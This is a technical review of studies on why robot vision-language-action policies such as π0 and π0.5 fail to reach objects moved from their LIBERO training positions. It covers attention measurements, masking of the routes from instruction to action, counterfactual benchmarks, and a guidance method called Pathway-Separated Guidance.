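Smaller policies can lose the ability to reach an object once it has moved a few centimetres. *Geometry Conditioning in an Embodied SLM* (2026) tested four versions of a policy with 0.8 billion parameters on two tasks, with the object at its usual place, 5 cm away and 10 cm away. The arm reached the object in 70–85% of episodes at the usual place, 15–55% at 5 cm and 5–10% at 10 cm. The policies succeeded in at most 3 in 20 episodes at 5 cm and in none at 10 cm. According to the study, the gripper's smallest distance from the object can't be used to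 distinguish a memorised layout from other control failures, and these policies also missed the object fairly often when nothing had moved. Even so, their reach rate fell as much over 10 cm as π0.5's did over 30 cm.

### Attention near the gripper

Zhang and colleagues suggest an explanation based on attention, the process by which a transformer updates each vector with a weighted mix of information from the others. π0.5 turns vectors called action tokens into arm movements. If these tokens give little weight to the image patches that show an object, the object can have little direct effect on the movement.

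These attention weights were measured in 1,378 episodes, with the ten Object items at their training places and the six grid places, at six moments within the first 30 commands of each episode. The words naming the object attended strongly to its patches in the main camera's image, however far the object was from the gripper. The action tokens attended less to the object the farther it was from the gripper, and this decline was steepest in the wrist camera's image.

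In the proposed sequence, the instruction starts a movement toward the training location. If the object is still near that location, the gripper comes close to it, the action tokens give the object's patches more weight, and the policy corrects the movement. If the object is far away, the gripper never gets close enough to trigger this correction. The policy continues to the training location, where its local tracking improves the grasp on whatever is there.

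A policy that only adjusts to something graspable near the gripper could reach an object after a short move without finding it by name. This would explain why π0 and π0-FAST reach some objects after short moves. They probably don't find the objects by name, because in the same study the attention from an object's name didn't follow the object in either policy. Such adjustment would also explain why π0.5 followed a substitute for 10 cm as readily as the requested item.

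The measurements are a weaker test of the explanation than they may appear, because they don't establish whether low weights at long distances send the arm to the wrong destination or result from its going there. An arm heading somewhere else doesn't get closer to the object, so its weights could stay low for that reason. To find out whether the weights affect the destination, researchers would have to change them directly while keeping the distance the same.

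Stronger attention to a moved object isn't always needed for a policy to reach it. In another of the paper's experiments, Zhang and colleagues prevented the action tokens from reading the instruction directly. π0.5 then reached more than twice as many swapped items, although its attention to them at the start of the episode hardly changed. The outcome may depend on the balance between the policy's visual input and how strongly the instruction biases it towards the old location. Distance could then change the outcome without being a fixed limit on what the policy can use.

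This explanation depends on the distance from the gripper to the object, which changes throughout a reach, while the tests measure how far the object is from its training location. The two distances are roughly equal once the gripper arrives at the training location. Before then, the arm could pass close to an object that was moved 40 cm but never come near one that was moved 20 cm in the opposite direction. That may be why π0.5 reached the wine bottle at C but not at E, though this is a guess without the arm's paths in those episodes.

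The distance measurements cover only π0.5, and the explanation may not extend to other policies. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA reached at most 2 of 40 Goal targets after moves under 20 cm, so any visual correction they make has a much shorter range than π0.5's.

The arm can reach most of the places more than 30 cm from the training location. When Zhang and colleagues added an artificial push toward the target's true position and suppressed the direct effect of the instruction, π0.5's gripper first closed on the target in 81% of the episodes at these distances.

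### Position changes on a physical arm

In *Affordance Field Intervention* (2025), Xu, Wang and colleagues provide some evidence from a physical robot. They trained π0 to control an AgileX Piper arm and changed the positions of the objects in its tasks. The table gives successes in 20 trials for three of the tasks.

| Task | Familiar positions | Changed positions |
|---|---|---|
| Put the carrot in the pot | 17 | 6 |
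| Take the lid off the pot | 20 | 8 |
| Put the pen in its slot | 16 | 11 |

Xu and colleagues illustrate the failures with two cases in which the arm went to the object's original location. π0 still completed 25 of the 60 trials with changed positions, but almost none of the swapped Object tasks in simulation. Shorter moves, more varied demonstrations, or the absence of another object at the old location could explain the difference. The results combine all position changes for a task into one score, so they can't show how quickly π0's success falls with distance on a real arm.

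## Whether the scene or the instruction selects the place

A position swap can't show whether the scene or the instruction sent the arm to the training place. Chen and colleagues point out that, outside the Goal suite, either the scene or the instruction alone is nearly enough to identify the task. Suppose butter now stands where the alphabet soup used to be, and the soup is still the object named in the instruction. A policy will go to the old place whether it recognises the soup task from the rest of the scene or associates the words "alphabet soup" with that place.

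Zhang and colleagues call the two explanations the scene shortcut and the instruction shortcut. In a scene shortcut, the arm goes where the scene's original task required, regardless of the instruction. In an instruction shortcut, the arm goes to the training location of the object named in the instruction, even if that object has moved. Researchers have found evidence for both.

### Evidence that policies ignore the instruction

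The simplest test is to remove the instruction. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on the Object suite hardly changed. They concluded that the model had in practice become a vision-action model, which acts on images alone.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran the same kind of test on three policies. In the table, the number before the arrow is the success rate in percent with the instruction, and the number after it is the rate without the instruction.

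| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 → 83.2 | 98.4 → 98.2 | 97.9 → 10.0 | 94.5 → 85.0 |
| π0 | 96.8 → 28.0 | 98.8 → 26.8 | 95.8 → 3.4 | 85.2 → 15.6 |
| π0.5 | 98.8 → 68.2 | 98.2 → 56.6 | 98.0 → 10.2 | 92.4 → 71.6 |

The policies differ in how much they depend on the instruction. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT doesn't need it, while π0's success rate falls by almost three quarters without it. Li found a similar drop for π0.

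On the Goal suite, even OpenVLA-OFT's success rate falls to 10%, because the shared scene doesn't reveal the task. Fei and colleagues report a significant drop only on the Long suite, which is hard to explain given Goal's shared scene. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), which covers 21,350 LIBERO episodes with OpenVLA-OFT, reports that when the instruction is meaningless, the arm in this scene carries out one default task, such as turning on the stove, and succeeds only when that happens to be the right one.

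*LangForce* (2026) tested a model that received no instructions in either training or testing. It completed 44.6% of episodes across 24 simulated tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions. A model can therefore do nearly as well on those tasks from images alone, but the result doesn't show what a policy trained with instructions does when the instruction and the scene disagree.

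Success without an instruction has the same limitation, because a missing instruction can't conflict with anything. So Fei and colleagues also changed the target, for example by asking for the tomato sauce in the alphabet soup's scene. Success dropped nearly to zero, most severely for OpenVLA-OFT, and in the episodes they inspected, the arm still tended to perform the original task. But the scores alone would fit either shortcut. The soup and the tomato sauce have different training slots, so an arm that went to the tomato sauce's old slot would also have failed.

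### LIBERO-CF

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark of such conflicts, LIBERO-CF, where CF stands for counterfactual. It keeps LIBERO's scenes and assigns them other tasks that the robot could carry out. The 50 tasks form four suites:

- **CF-Spatial** (15 tasks) mostly asks for objects that were only background in the demonstrations, such as the cookie box.
- **CF-Object** (10 tasks) asks for a different item in the scene.
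- **CF-Long** (10 tasks) gives longer tasks new targets.
- **CF-OOD** (15 tasks) asks for objects that never appeared in fine-tuning, such as a banana.

The benchmark records whether the gripper touches the requested object and whether the robot completes the requested task. It records the same two results for the scene's original task. The table gives averages over the four suites, in percent.

| Policy | Touched requested object | Touched original object | Completed requested task | Completed original task |
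|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

Although one episode can count in both "touched" columns, all three policies touched the original object far more often than the requested one. Fang and colleagues call this a vision shortcut, meaning the scene triggers a well-practised behaviour and the instruction has too little influence to override it.

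Fang and colleagues also removed the original object from the CF-Spatial scenes. Contact with the requested object then rose from 6.8% to 31.9% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 70.9% to 92.7% for π0, and from 39.3% to 68.5% for π0.5. The original object may have been attracting the arm, as they suggest. But removing it also made the scene less indicative of the old task, so the experiment doesn't establish which effect raised the contact rates.

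The results for π0.5 indicate that it doesn't ignore language altogether. Fang and colleagues mapped where it grasped in 50 trials. With the training instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the original object, and with a new instruction they spread to the requested object as well. In Zhang and colleagues' run of the benchmark, π0.5 put the cookie box on the plate in 60% and 62% of episodes in two scenes, although the robot picks up a bowl in every Spatial demonstration. But in three other scenes it completed the same task in 22% of episodes or fewer, and it almost never reached the ramekin.

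CF-Object has a further problem because the suite's objects share two training slots. The salad dressing and the tomato sauce, for example, had the same slot in training. If an arm in the salad dressing's scene is asked for the tomato sauce and takes the salad dressing, it may be following the scene or going to the tomato sauce's training place. π0 touched the original object in 59.4% of CF-Object episodes and π0.5 in 68.8%, and some of those contacts could result from the instruction shortcut.

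### Evidence that instructions retrieve demonstrated tasks

Chen and colleagues found that changing the instruction sometimes made π0.5 perform a task that was neither the scene's original one nor the one requested. Of these 53 cases, 44 come from the Goal suite. The table breaks down the main Goal tests by what changed in the instruction.

| Change | Rollouts | Original task | Another demonstrated task | Requested task | No coherent movement |
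|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Object | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Destination | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Two or more of these | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 | 2 |

With two or more changes to the instruction, π0.5 switched to another demonstrated task in 21 of 30 rollouts and never did what the instruction asked. The instruction clearly affected which demonstrated movement the policy chose, because a policy that ignored the words would not have switched tasks when they changed.

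The switch was also visible inside the model. For 45 of these rollouts, Chen and colleagues compared the internal state produced by the changed instruction with the states produced by the ten original instructions in the same scene. In 34 cases, the closest state belonged to the task that π0.5 carried out. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22 cases, so the internal state reflected more than shared words.

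The Goal suite is the best place to look for this effect because its tasks share a scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. On the Spatial suite, π0.5 kept to the original behaviour in all 30 rollouts where the instruction gave a new destination and in 24 of 30 where it gave a new object name. Every Spatial demonstration moves a black bowl to a plate, so training never required the policy to use the object or destination name.

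### Three possible destinations in one scene

Zhang and colleagues separated the two shortcuts with a test in which each predicts a different destination. They left an Object scene as it was and gave the training instruction for another item in it. In the alphabet soup's scene, for instance, they asked for the cream cheese. The arm then had three places to go:

- the soup's place, if the policy follows the scene
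- the cream cheese's training place, where a different item now stands, if the policy follows an instruction shortcut
- the cream cheese itself, if the policy finds the named object

Only five of the ten changed requests in LIBERO-PRO's Object suite allow this comparison. In four of the others, the requested item and the original target have the same training location. The remaining one is a request for the soup in the cream cheese's scene, where the soup is at its own training location. The table shows where the gripper first closed in the five usable scenes.

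| Policy | Episodes | Scene's original place | Requested item's training place | Requested item | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The scene determined where OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA reached in every episode, and where SmolVLA reached in most. The three π policies mostly went to the requested item's training place, although nothing in the unchanged scene indicated that place. Across all six policies, the gripper first closed on the requested item in only 2 of 1,000 episodes.

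The unusable soup request shows how an instruction shortcut can look like understanding. When asked for the soup in that scene, π0 and π0-FAST reached it in all 50 episodes and put it in the basket in 94% and 98% of them, respectively. Neither reached the requested item in any of the 450 episodes with the other nine requests. On a benchmark with only the soup request, both would have appeared to follow instructions almost perfectly.

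The test's 200 episodes cover only five combinations of scene and request, each repeated 40 times. All 36 of π0.5's returns to the scene's original place could therefore come from a single scene.

The tested versions of OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA were trained only on the Object suite, where the scene alone always identifies the task. The π policies were also trained on the Goal suite, where they needed the instruction. This difference may contribute to the result but probably doesn't explain all of it. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites never reached the soup in the cream cheese's scene, although a policy that chose the place from the instruction would have gone straight to it. SmolVLA was also trained on all four suites and still mostly followed the scene.

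### Inserting another task's internal state

Chen and colleagues also intervened inside π0.5, whose action module reads a cache, a stored set of vectors computed from the images and the instruction. Each time the policy predicted new actions, they replaced the current cache with one computed from the first image and instruction of another Object task. The robot was still in the original scene, which also contained the other task's object.

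The experiment covered all 50 possible pairs of tasks, with four rollouts per pair. With a cache from the other task, the arm ended nearer that task's object than the original task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, compared with 0 of 200 controls that kept a cache from the original task. Replacing GR00T-N1.7's internal features in a similar way had the same effect in 121 of 200 rollouts. The original task's success rate fell from 100% to zero in both models, but neither ever completed the other task.

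The experiment shows that this internal state can redirect the arm, but it can't show that the instruction alone does so, because the inserted cache also contained an image of the other task's scene. A policy that chose the place from the scene alone could produce the same result. The cache was frozen at the first image, so the policy had no current view of the table, which may be why it never completed a task.

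With π0.5, the arm ended nearer the other object in all four rollouts for 25 of the 50 pairs and in none for 21. The two training slots may partly explain this split. When both tasks have the same slot, an arm that reaches for the inserted task's usual place would go to the original object and count as a failure. If the pairs were spread evenly over the ten items, the two tasks would share a slot in about 22 of the 50. Chen and colleagues don't test this explanation.

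Two smaller experiments better isolate the effect of the instruction. In the first, Chen and colleagues kept the image of the Goal scene fixed and inserted the cache for each of the ten instructions in turn, for a single prediction each. The predicted movement shifted toward the demonstrated path of the inserted task, with an average cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.18 for the other tasks (1 would mean the same direction). In the second, they gave recorded images from a physical UR5e arm to three fine-tuned versions of π0.5. Replacing only the instruction's part of the cache redirected the predicted actions to the other object in about three quarters of 48 pairs, while replacing only the image's part did so in about one fifth. No arm moved in either experiment, but both suggest that the instruction strongly influences the destination in π0.5.

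### How far differences between models explain the disagreement

Much of the disagreement comes from generalising across models. OpenVLA-OFT provides the clearest evidence that policies ignore language, and it follows the scene in the Object suite. Most of the evidence for retrieval by instruction comes from π0 and π0.5. This difference helps to explain Li's test with only two instructions, where both π0 and OpenVLA-OFT scored above 90% even though most of the names were wrong. Probably π0 succeeded because each wrong name belonged to the right slot, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded because the name didn't matter.

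Results for π0.5 conflict. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) also requested other items in unchanged Object scenes. π0.5 headed for the original target in 86.5% of trials and for the requested item in 13.0%. On a physical robot with six scenes, the figures were 80.8% and 10.8%. In Zhang and colleagues' test, however, π0.5 went to the scene's original place in only 18% of episodes.

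Shared training slots can explain only part of the gap. Each slot belongs to five items, so at most four of the five other items in a scene can share the original target's slot. If Jiang, Cao and colleagues tested every item equally often, an instruction shortcut alone could send the arm to the original target in at most 80% of trials. If only four in ten requests shared a slot, as in LIBERO-PRO, π0.5 must have followed the scene in about three quarters of the other requests. The two groups may also have used different fine-tuned versions of π0.5, which can behave quite differently after a swap.

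The same bound applies to three other models. GR00T-N1.7 headed for the original target in 96.5% of the simulated trials, and the world-action models FastWAM and LingBot-VA did so in 98.3% and 96.3%. These rates are so far above 80% that the scene must have determined the place in most of the trials in which the slots differed.

A single model can also learn both associations. When Jiang, Cao and colleagues replaced the object names in the instructions with random nouns, π0.5 still completed 96.6% of the Object tasks. A random noun usually has no associated training place, so the scene probably determined the destination. When they replaced the instructions with an unrelated sentence, success fell to 64.9%, so the rest of the wording also mattered. For π0.5, the scene may determine the destination when the wording has no associated training place, while the instruction may often determine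 it when it names an item with a different training place.

Whether the scene or the instruction selects the place depends on the task suite as well as the model. OpenVLA-OFT follows the scene in the Object suite, but it completes 97.9% of Goal tasks with an instruction and only 10.0% without one, so the instruction must select the task in that suite. It still almost never reached Goal objects that had been moved to empty places. Reliance on the scene can't fully explain those failures, because all ten Goal tasks share the same scene.

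## Whether the policy locates the moved object

An arm that goes to the old place may belong to a policy that can't find the moved object, or to one that finds it and goes to the old place anyway. Zhang and colleagues consider three possibilities: robot training destroyed the visual grounding, the policy still locates the object but the arm's movement ignores the location, or the location does affect the movement and something else usually outweighs it. Each makes different predictions:

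| Visual grounding | Attention from the object's name | Reaches if the location can't get to the arm | Reaches if the competing influence is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | doesn't follow the object | unchanged | unchanged |
| Kept but unused | follows the object | unchanged | unchanged |
| Used but overridden | follows the object | fewer | more |

Attention can therefore help to identify lost grounding, but only an intervention can separate unused grounding from overridden grounding.

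### Identifying the object without locating it

A policy can encode which object the instruction names without locating it. Jiang, Cao and colleagues tested whether policies encode the object's identity by using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal vectors. They used 60 combinations of scene and instruction from the Object suite and 36 from a physical robot. The probes identified the named object almost perfectly in π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, although both policies usually reached for a different object in the same kind of test.

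So the policy retains information about the request. But the probes used the vectors for the instruction's own words, and the vectors for "BBQ sauce" will probably reveal those words whether or not the policy has found the bottle.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues also found that, in π0.5's middle layers, these vectors grouped by requested item before fine-tuning and mainly by scene afterwards. This fits their finding that the arm usually follows the scene, but they say their measurements don't establish a cause.

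### Attention from names to image patches

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the policy locates the object by measuring the attention weights from the tokens of the object's name to the image patches showing it. They divided these weights by the average for all patches, so a value of 1 means that the object's patches receive no more attention than the average patch.

Nine objects were each moved to six new places, and the attention weights from the moved object's name to image patches were averaged over all layers and attention heads. As a control, attention to the same patches was measured from the name of another object in the scene.

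| Policy | Attention from the object's own name | Attention from another object's name |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 6.38 | 1.30 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| SmolVLA | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| π0-FAST | 1.23 | 0.63 |
| π0 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Only π0.5 clearly attends to the moved object when the instruction names it. After the wine bottle was moved, the share of attention from its name to the new location rose from 0% to 30%. For each of the other eight objects, at most 2% of the name's attention stayed on the training location.

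Attention weights show where a token takes information from, but not what that information is or whether the arm's movement depends on it. The averages could also hide a few heads that track the object, so a value near 1 doesn't prove that grounding is lost. π0-FAST may be an example, since it reached the swapped wine bottle in about half of its episodes even though its name attention didn't follow the bottle. Local tracking may have guided the arm there, or information about the bottle's location may have reached the arm in a way that the average doesn't capture.

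Even in π0.5, an item's training location attracts some attention. When Zhang and colleagues left the scene unchanged and requested a different item, attention from that item's name to the item itself was 4.50 times the average, and attention from the name to whatever stood at the item's training location was 2.30 times the average.

### Differences that predate LIBERO

The three π policies all start from the vision-language model PaliGemma and are fine-tuned on the same LIBERO demonstrations, but their robot pretraining in between differs. Zhang and colleagues measured name attention at each stage. In PaliGemma, attention to the moved object was well above average. It was similarly high in the π0.5 base model, which had robot pretraining but no LIBERO fine-tuning. In the π0 and π0-FAST base models it was below average, and for all nine objects it was lower than in the π0.5 base model.

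LIBERO fine-tuning therefore didn't create the difference between π0.5 and π0. Robot pretraining doesn't always remove this kind of attention, since π0.5 kept it.

The comparison doesn't show which part of π0.5's pretraining preserved it. The model's developers mixed robot recordings with other material, including perceptual tasks on web images, which may have helped. But Zhang and colleagues compared finished models that differ in several ways, rather than versions that differ in only one. They also measured only the base models' attention, so it is unknown whether the π0.5 base model would reach moved objects more often than the others.

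### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

In π0.5, image tokens and instruction tokens can read each other, and the action tokens can read both. The instruction can therefore influence the arm by two routes:

- **Through the image.** The image tokens read the instruction, which changes the vectors of the patches showing the named object. The action tokens then read those patches.
- **Directly.** The action tokens read the instruction tokens.

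Zhang and colleagues checked the first step of the image route by replacing the requested object's name in the instruction with that of another visible object. In π0.5, the vectors for the requested object's patches changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as those for patches showing neither object. In π0, the ratio was only about 0.4 to 0.5. So the instruction marks the named object in π0.5's image tokens but not in π0's.

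They then blocked each route with a mask that sets the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer and head. One mask stops the image tokens from attending to the instruction, and the other stops the action tokens from doing so. Neither mask changes the images or the wording. To check the masks, they reordered the instruction's words with the image route blocked, and the image tokens didn't change. With the direct route blocked, altering the instruction tokens' vectors didn't change the predicted actions.

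The table shows where the gripper first closed in five Object tasks after a position swap, with 200 episodes per row. It uses the conservative count, so episodes where the gripper first closed on a requested item in the other training slot appear under "Other slot".

| Policy | Blocked route | Requested item | Training place | Other slot | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | none | 29 | 119 | 14 | 38 |
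| π0.5 | image | 0 | 112 | 33 | 55 |
| π0.5 | direct | 64 | 61 | 41 | 34 |
| π0.5 | both | 4 | 86 | 74 | 36 |
| π0 | none | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0 | image | 0 | 126 | 72 | 2 |
| π0 | direct | 0 | 198 | 0 | 2 |
| π0 | both | 2 | 128 | 69 | 1 |

Blocking the image route eliminated all 29 of π0.5's reaches, so the policy must have used the location that route carries. Blocking the direct route raised the number of reaches to 64 and nearly halved how often π0.5 closed its gripper at the training location. Task success rose from 15 to 81 episodes. These results would be expected if π0.5 uses the object's location but the direct route often overrides it. In a repeat with 250 episodes per condition, π0.5 made 35 reaches with no mask, none with the image route blocked and 71 with the direct route blocked.

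A mask could also reduce reaches by damaging the policy. Damage can't be the whole explanation, because π0.5 still reached the requested item in 213 of 250 episodes with the image route blocked and every object in its usual place. Most of the misses came from a single task. But when the mask reduced reaches after the swap, the arm went more often to the other slot or elsewhere instead of closing the gripper at the training place. The mask therefore probably disrupts more than the policy's information about the object's location.

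With both routes blocked, the instruction can't influence the arm, yet the gripper still closed at the training location in 86 episodes. The images alone must account for some of the policy's tendency to reach there.

### Why the standard test hides the conflict

With the objects in their original positions and the direct route blocked, π0.5 reached the requested item in 199 of 200 episodes. Blocking the direct route had almost no effect because both routes lead to the same place unless the object has moved.

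In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) found similar results on LIBERO's original tasks. The table gives π0.5's success rates in percent, with 200 episodes per suite. Their second mask is broader than the image mask of Zhang and colleagues, because it also stops the instruction tokens from reading the image.

| Mask | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
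| Actions can't read the instruction | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 39.0 |
| Images and instruction can't read each other | 77.0 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| Both | 70.5 | 46.0 | 10.5 | 71.5 |

The direct route is almost unnecessary on the first three suites but apparently matters more on Long. The Long results are hard to interpret because success was higher with both masks than with either alone.

The Goal results show that the direct route from the instruction to the action tokens isn't enough to select a task when the scene doesn't reveal it. π0.5 succeeded in only 11.5% of episodes when the image and instruction tokens couldn't attend to each other, even though its action tokens could still attend to the instruction.

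Shi and colleagues stress that masks of this kind test whether a route is necessary, not whether it is sufficient. Their tests also left the objects in place, so they can't show which route determines the policy's action when an object has been moved from its training location.

The result doesn't hold for every architecture. OpenVLA's image tokens come before the instruction, so they can't attend to it. When Shi and colleagues blocked its action tokens from attending to the text, success fell to zero on all four suites.

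### The alphabet soup episodes

In the swapped alphabet soup task, the butter is where the soup used to be. Zhang and colleagues ran this task with a different instruction in each route, using 50 episodes per combination.

With the soup instruction in both routes, the gripper first closed on the soup in 21 episodes and on the butter, which now occupied the soup's training location, in 29. Zhang and colleagues then masked the soup instruction in the direct route but left it in the image route. With this mask, the gripper closed on the soup in 41 episodes and on the butter in nine. In one pair of episodes with the same start state and random noise, the arm went to the butter without the mask and to the soup with it.

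Giving the direct route another object's instruction, instead of no instruction, also reduced the number of times the gripper closed on the butter to nine. So the improvement comes from the action tokens no longer receiving the soup instruction directly, and it doesn't require leaving that route without any instruction.

The reverse test kept the soup instruction in the direct route and removed it from the image route. The gripper again closed on the butter in 29 episodes. It never closed on the butter when the soup instruction was removed from both routes. The direct route can therefore send the arm to the soup's training location without help from the image route.

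The two routes don't separate location from memory perfectly. The gripper still closed on the butter nine times, and this ended only when the image tokens, too, stopped attending to the soup instruction. The image route must therefore also contribute to the policy's tendency to reach for the old location.

A second example, with the orange juice, is less clear. When the direct route carried another object's instruction, the gripper closed at that object's training location in 16 of 50 episodes. It never closed there when the route carried the juice instruction or nothing. But the juice instruction didn't similarly send the arm to the juice's own training location.

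### Which tokens carry the location

The pull toward the old place doesn't come from the object's name alone. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the action tokens from reading the name but not the rest of the instruction, π0.5 reached for the moved object 30 times, compared with 29 without a mask. Blocking the whole instruction raised the count to 64. When they instead blocked the image tokens from reading just the name, π0.5 never reached for the moved object.

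The other instruction tokens probably already contain information from the name and the image when the action tokens attend to them. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (Swann, Papillon and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this in π0.5 and two other policies, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. The study used activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes.

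For example, one run asks for an apple and the other for a banana, and the two fruits trade places between the runs. If the copied vectors carry the banana's identity, the arm should head for the banana in the current scene. If they carry its location, the arm should head for where the banana stood in the other run. The size of the effect is

E = (p − o) · (r − o) / |r − o|²

Here o is the original movement, p is the movement after patching, and r is the movement the policy makes in the original scene when asked for the other object. E is 0 if patching doesn't shift the movement toward r, and 1 if patching shifts it all the way to r.

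In the early and middle layers, the token for the object's name determined which object the arm headed for. In later layers, other text tokens carried the location, as did the image tokens in π0.5. Patching three neighbouring layers of π0.5 gave an E of over 0.7. To check this on a physical robot, Swann and colleagues restricted π0.5's action module to reading layers 14 to 16. The restricted model succeeded in 67 of 100 trials, compared with 64 for the full model.

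These results support the idea that π0.5's image tokens carry the location of the requested object. They also complicate the account of the direct route, because text tokens that carry the object's current location could guide the arm toward the object as well as away from it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the direct route isn't independent of the image, but their masks show that its net effect after a swap is to pull the arm toward the training location.

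### The same failure in π0

Neither mask helped π0. With the direct route blocked, it still closed the gripper at the training location in 198 of 200 episodes. With the image route blocked, it instead closed the gripper at the other training slot in many episodes, but no episode counted as a reach.

The masks also affected the two policies' attention differently. Blocking the image route made π0.5's action tokens attend to the requested object 0.54 times as much as usual in the median episode. In π0, neither mask changed this attention by more than about 3%.

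Judging by the counts, π0's instruction seems to act almost entirely through the image route. Blocking the direct route made no difference, whether or not the image route was open. Opening the image route raised the number of closes at the training location from about 127 to nearly 200. The image route therefore seems to strengthen π0's tendency to go to the training location, whereas it helps π0.5 find the moved object.

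Lost grounding best explains π0's behavior, given its low name attention and the absence of reaches under either mask. This explanation isn't certain, because the policy could still encode the object's new location in a form that neither measurement detects. But π0 clearly differs from π0.5, even though both usually send the arm to the training location.

### BBQ sauce and chocolate pudding

π0.5 can also fail for different reasons on different objects. After the swaps, it never reached the BBQ sauce or the chocolate pudding, so the two failures look identical from its behavior alone.

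Zhang and colleagues compared the attention each item received from its own name with the most it received from any other item's name. For the pudding, alphabet soup, butter and orange juice, the item's own name gave the higher value in all ten images they checked. For the BBQ sauce, another item's name gave the higher value in all ten. π0.5 seems able to pick out the pudding by name but not the BBQ sauce.

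Suppressing the direct route's effect increased reaches for the soup and the butter but not for the BBQ sauce. Zhang and colleagues' guidance method, built from the two masks, reached the pudding in 48% of episodes and the BBQ sauce in none. The sauce's new location is within range, since the fine-tuned version, RSS, reached it there in 98% of episodes.

π0.5 did reach the BBQ sauce in five of ten episodes when it had moved only about 12 cm to an empty place, which local tracking could explain.

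The BBQ sauce may also explain an apparent disagreement between the two studies of attention. Jiang, Cao and colleagues illustrate π0.5's poor grounding with a scene in which they changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce. Attention from the object's name stayed on the tomato sauce, and the arm picked it up. That seems to contradict the average of 6.38, but BBQ sauce is the one item of the five for which Zhang and colleagues also found no preference for the right object. The two sauces also occupied the same place in training, so the attention may have stayed on the scene's original target or gone to the BBQ sauce's training place.

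## Redirecting the arm without retraining

π0.5 can locate many moved objects, but information that its action tokens read directly from the instruction often pulls the arm back to the training place. Blocking that direct route helped, but π0.5 still missed the moved object in most episodes. Researchers have tried two ways of doing better while leaving the policy's weights alone. One strengthens the policy's own information about where the object is, and the other gets the location from a separate model.

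### Pathway-Separated Guidance

Zhang and colleagues turned their masks into a correction called Pathway-Separated Guidance, or PSG. It works on the small steps by which π0.5 shifts random numbers into a movement. At each step, the action module outputs a velocity, v, which gives the direction and size of the next shift. (It is not the speed of the arm.) Running the same step with part of the attention masked gives a different velocity, and the difference measures what the masked part contributed:

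v_g = v − v(main-camera image tokens can't read the names)

v_d = v − v(action tokens can't read the instruction)

The first is the grounding effect, which mostly carries where the named object is. The second is the direct effect, which after a move tends to point to the training place. PSG replaces v with

v + a·v_g − b·v_d, where a = 5 and b = 1

Setting b = 1 removes the direct effect completely. In an invented example, the left–right component of the velocity v is −0.5, where positive numbers point toward the moved object, so the arm is heading for the old place. If masking the names gives −0.6, v_g is +0.1. If masking the direct route gives −0.1, v_d is −0.4. The corrected velocity is −0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = +0.4. The arm now turns toward the object because PSG has amplified the weak pull toward it and removed the opposing pull.

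To produce a chunk of actions, the model first processes the images and the instruction twice, once normally and once with every noun phrase in the instruction, including the destination, hidden from the main camera's image tokens. The action module then starts from random numbers and takes ten steps. In each step it computes three velocities from the same half-finished actions: the normal one, one with the noun phrases hidden and one with the direct route blocked. PSG combines them for the six numbers that move the hand and keeps the normal velocity for the gripper. After the tenth step, the robot executes the first five actions and the process starts again with new images, without the policy ever being given the object's location.

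### Results with π0.5

The table gives reach rates and task success in percent, first for π0.5 alone and then with PSG.

| Test | Reach | Reach, PSG | Success | Success, PSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position swap, Object | 22.0 | 52.6 | 16.6 | 40.8 |
| Position swap, Goal | 75.8 | 87.0 | 33.2 | 40.8 |
| Position swap, Spatial | 90.0 | 90.0 | 45.2 | 52.4 |
| Goal object moved under 20 cm | 100 | 100 | 47.5 | 85.0 |
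| Goal object moved 20–30 cm | 55 | 100 | 57.5 | 75.0 |
| Goal object moved over 30 cm | 24 | 50 | 6 | 13 |
| LIBERO-Plus layout | 94.5 | 93.7 | 85.8 | 82.5 |
| Original tasks | – | – | 96.7 | 95.2 |

PSG more than doubled the reach rate on swapped Object items, while performance on the original tasks fell by 1.5 points. It rarely prevents a reach that would have happened without it. When Zhang and colleagues paired the 500 Object episodes by task and start state, PSG gained 153 reaches and lost none. Under a conservative count that excludes items moved to the other training slot, the reach rate rose from 14.0% to 46.4%.

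PSG helps much more with some items than with others. With it, π0.5 reached the milk in 46 of 50 episodes, up from none, and the orange juice in all 50, up from 14. It still never reached the salad dressing, the ketchup or the BBQ sauce, and it reached the tomato sauce once. It also still fails on most long moves in the Object suite. On the grid of new places, PSG increased the number of successful reaches from 16 to 67 of 143 when the object had been moved 20 to 30 cm, but only from 0 to 17 of 246 when it had been moved farther.

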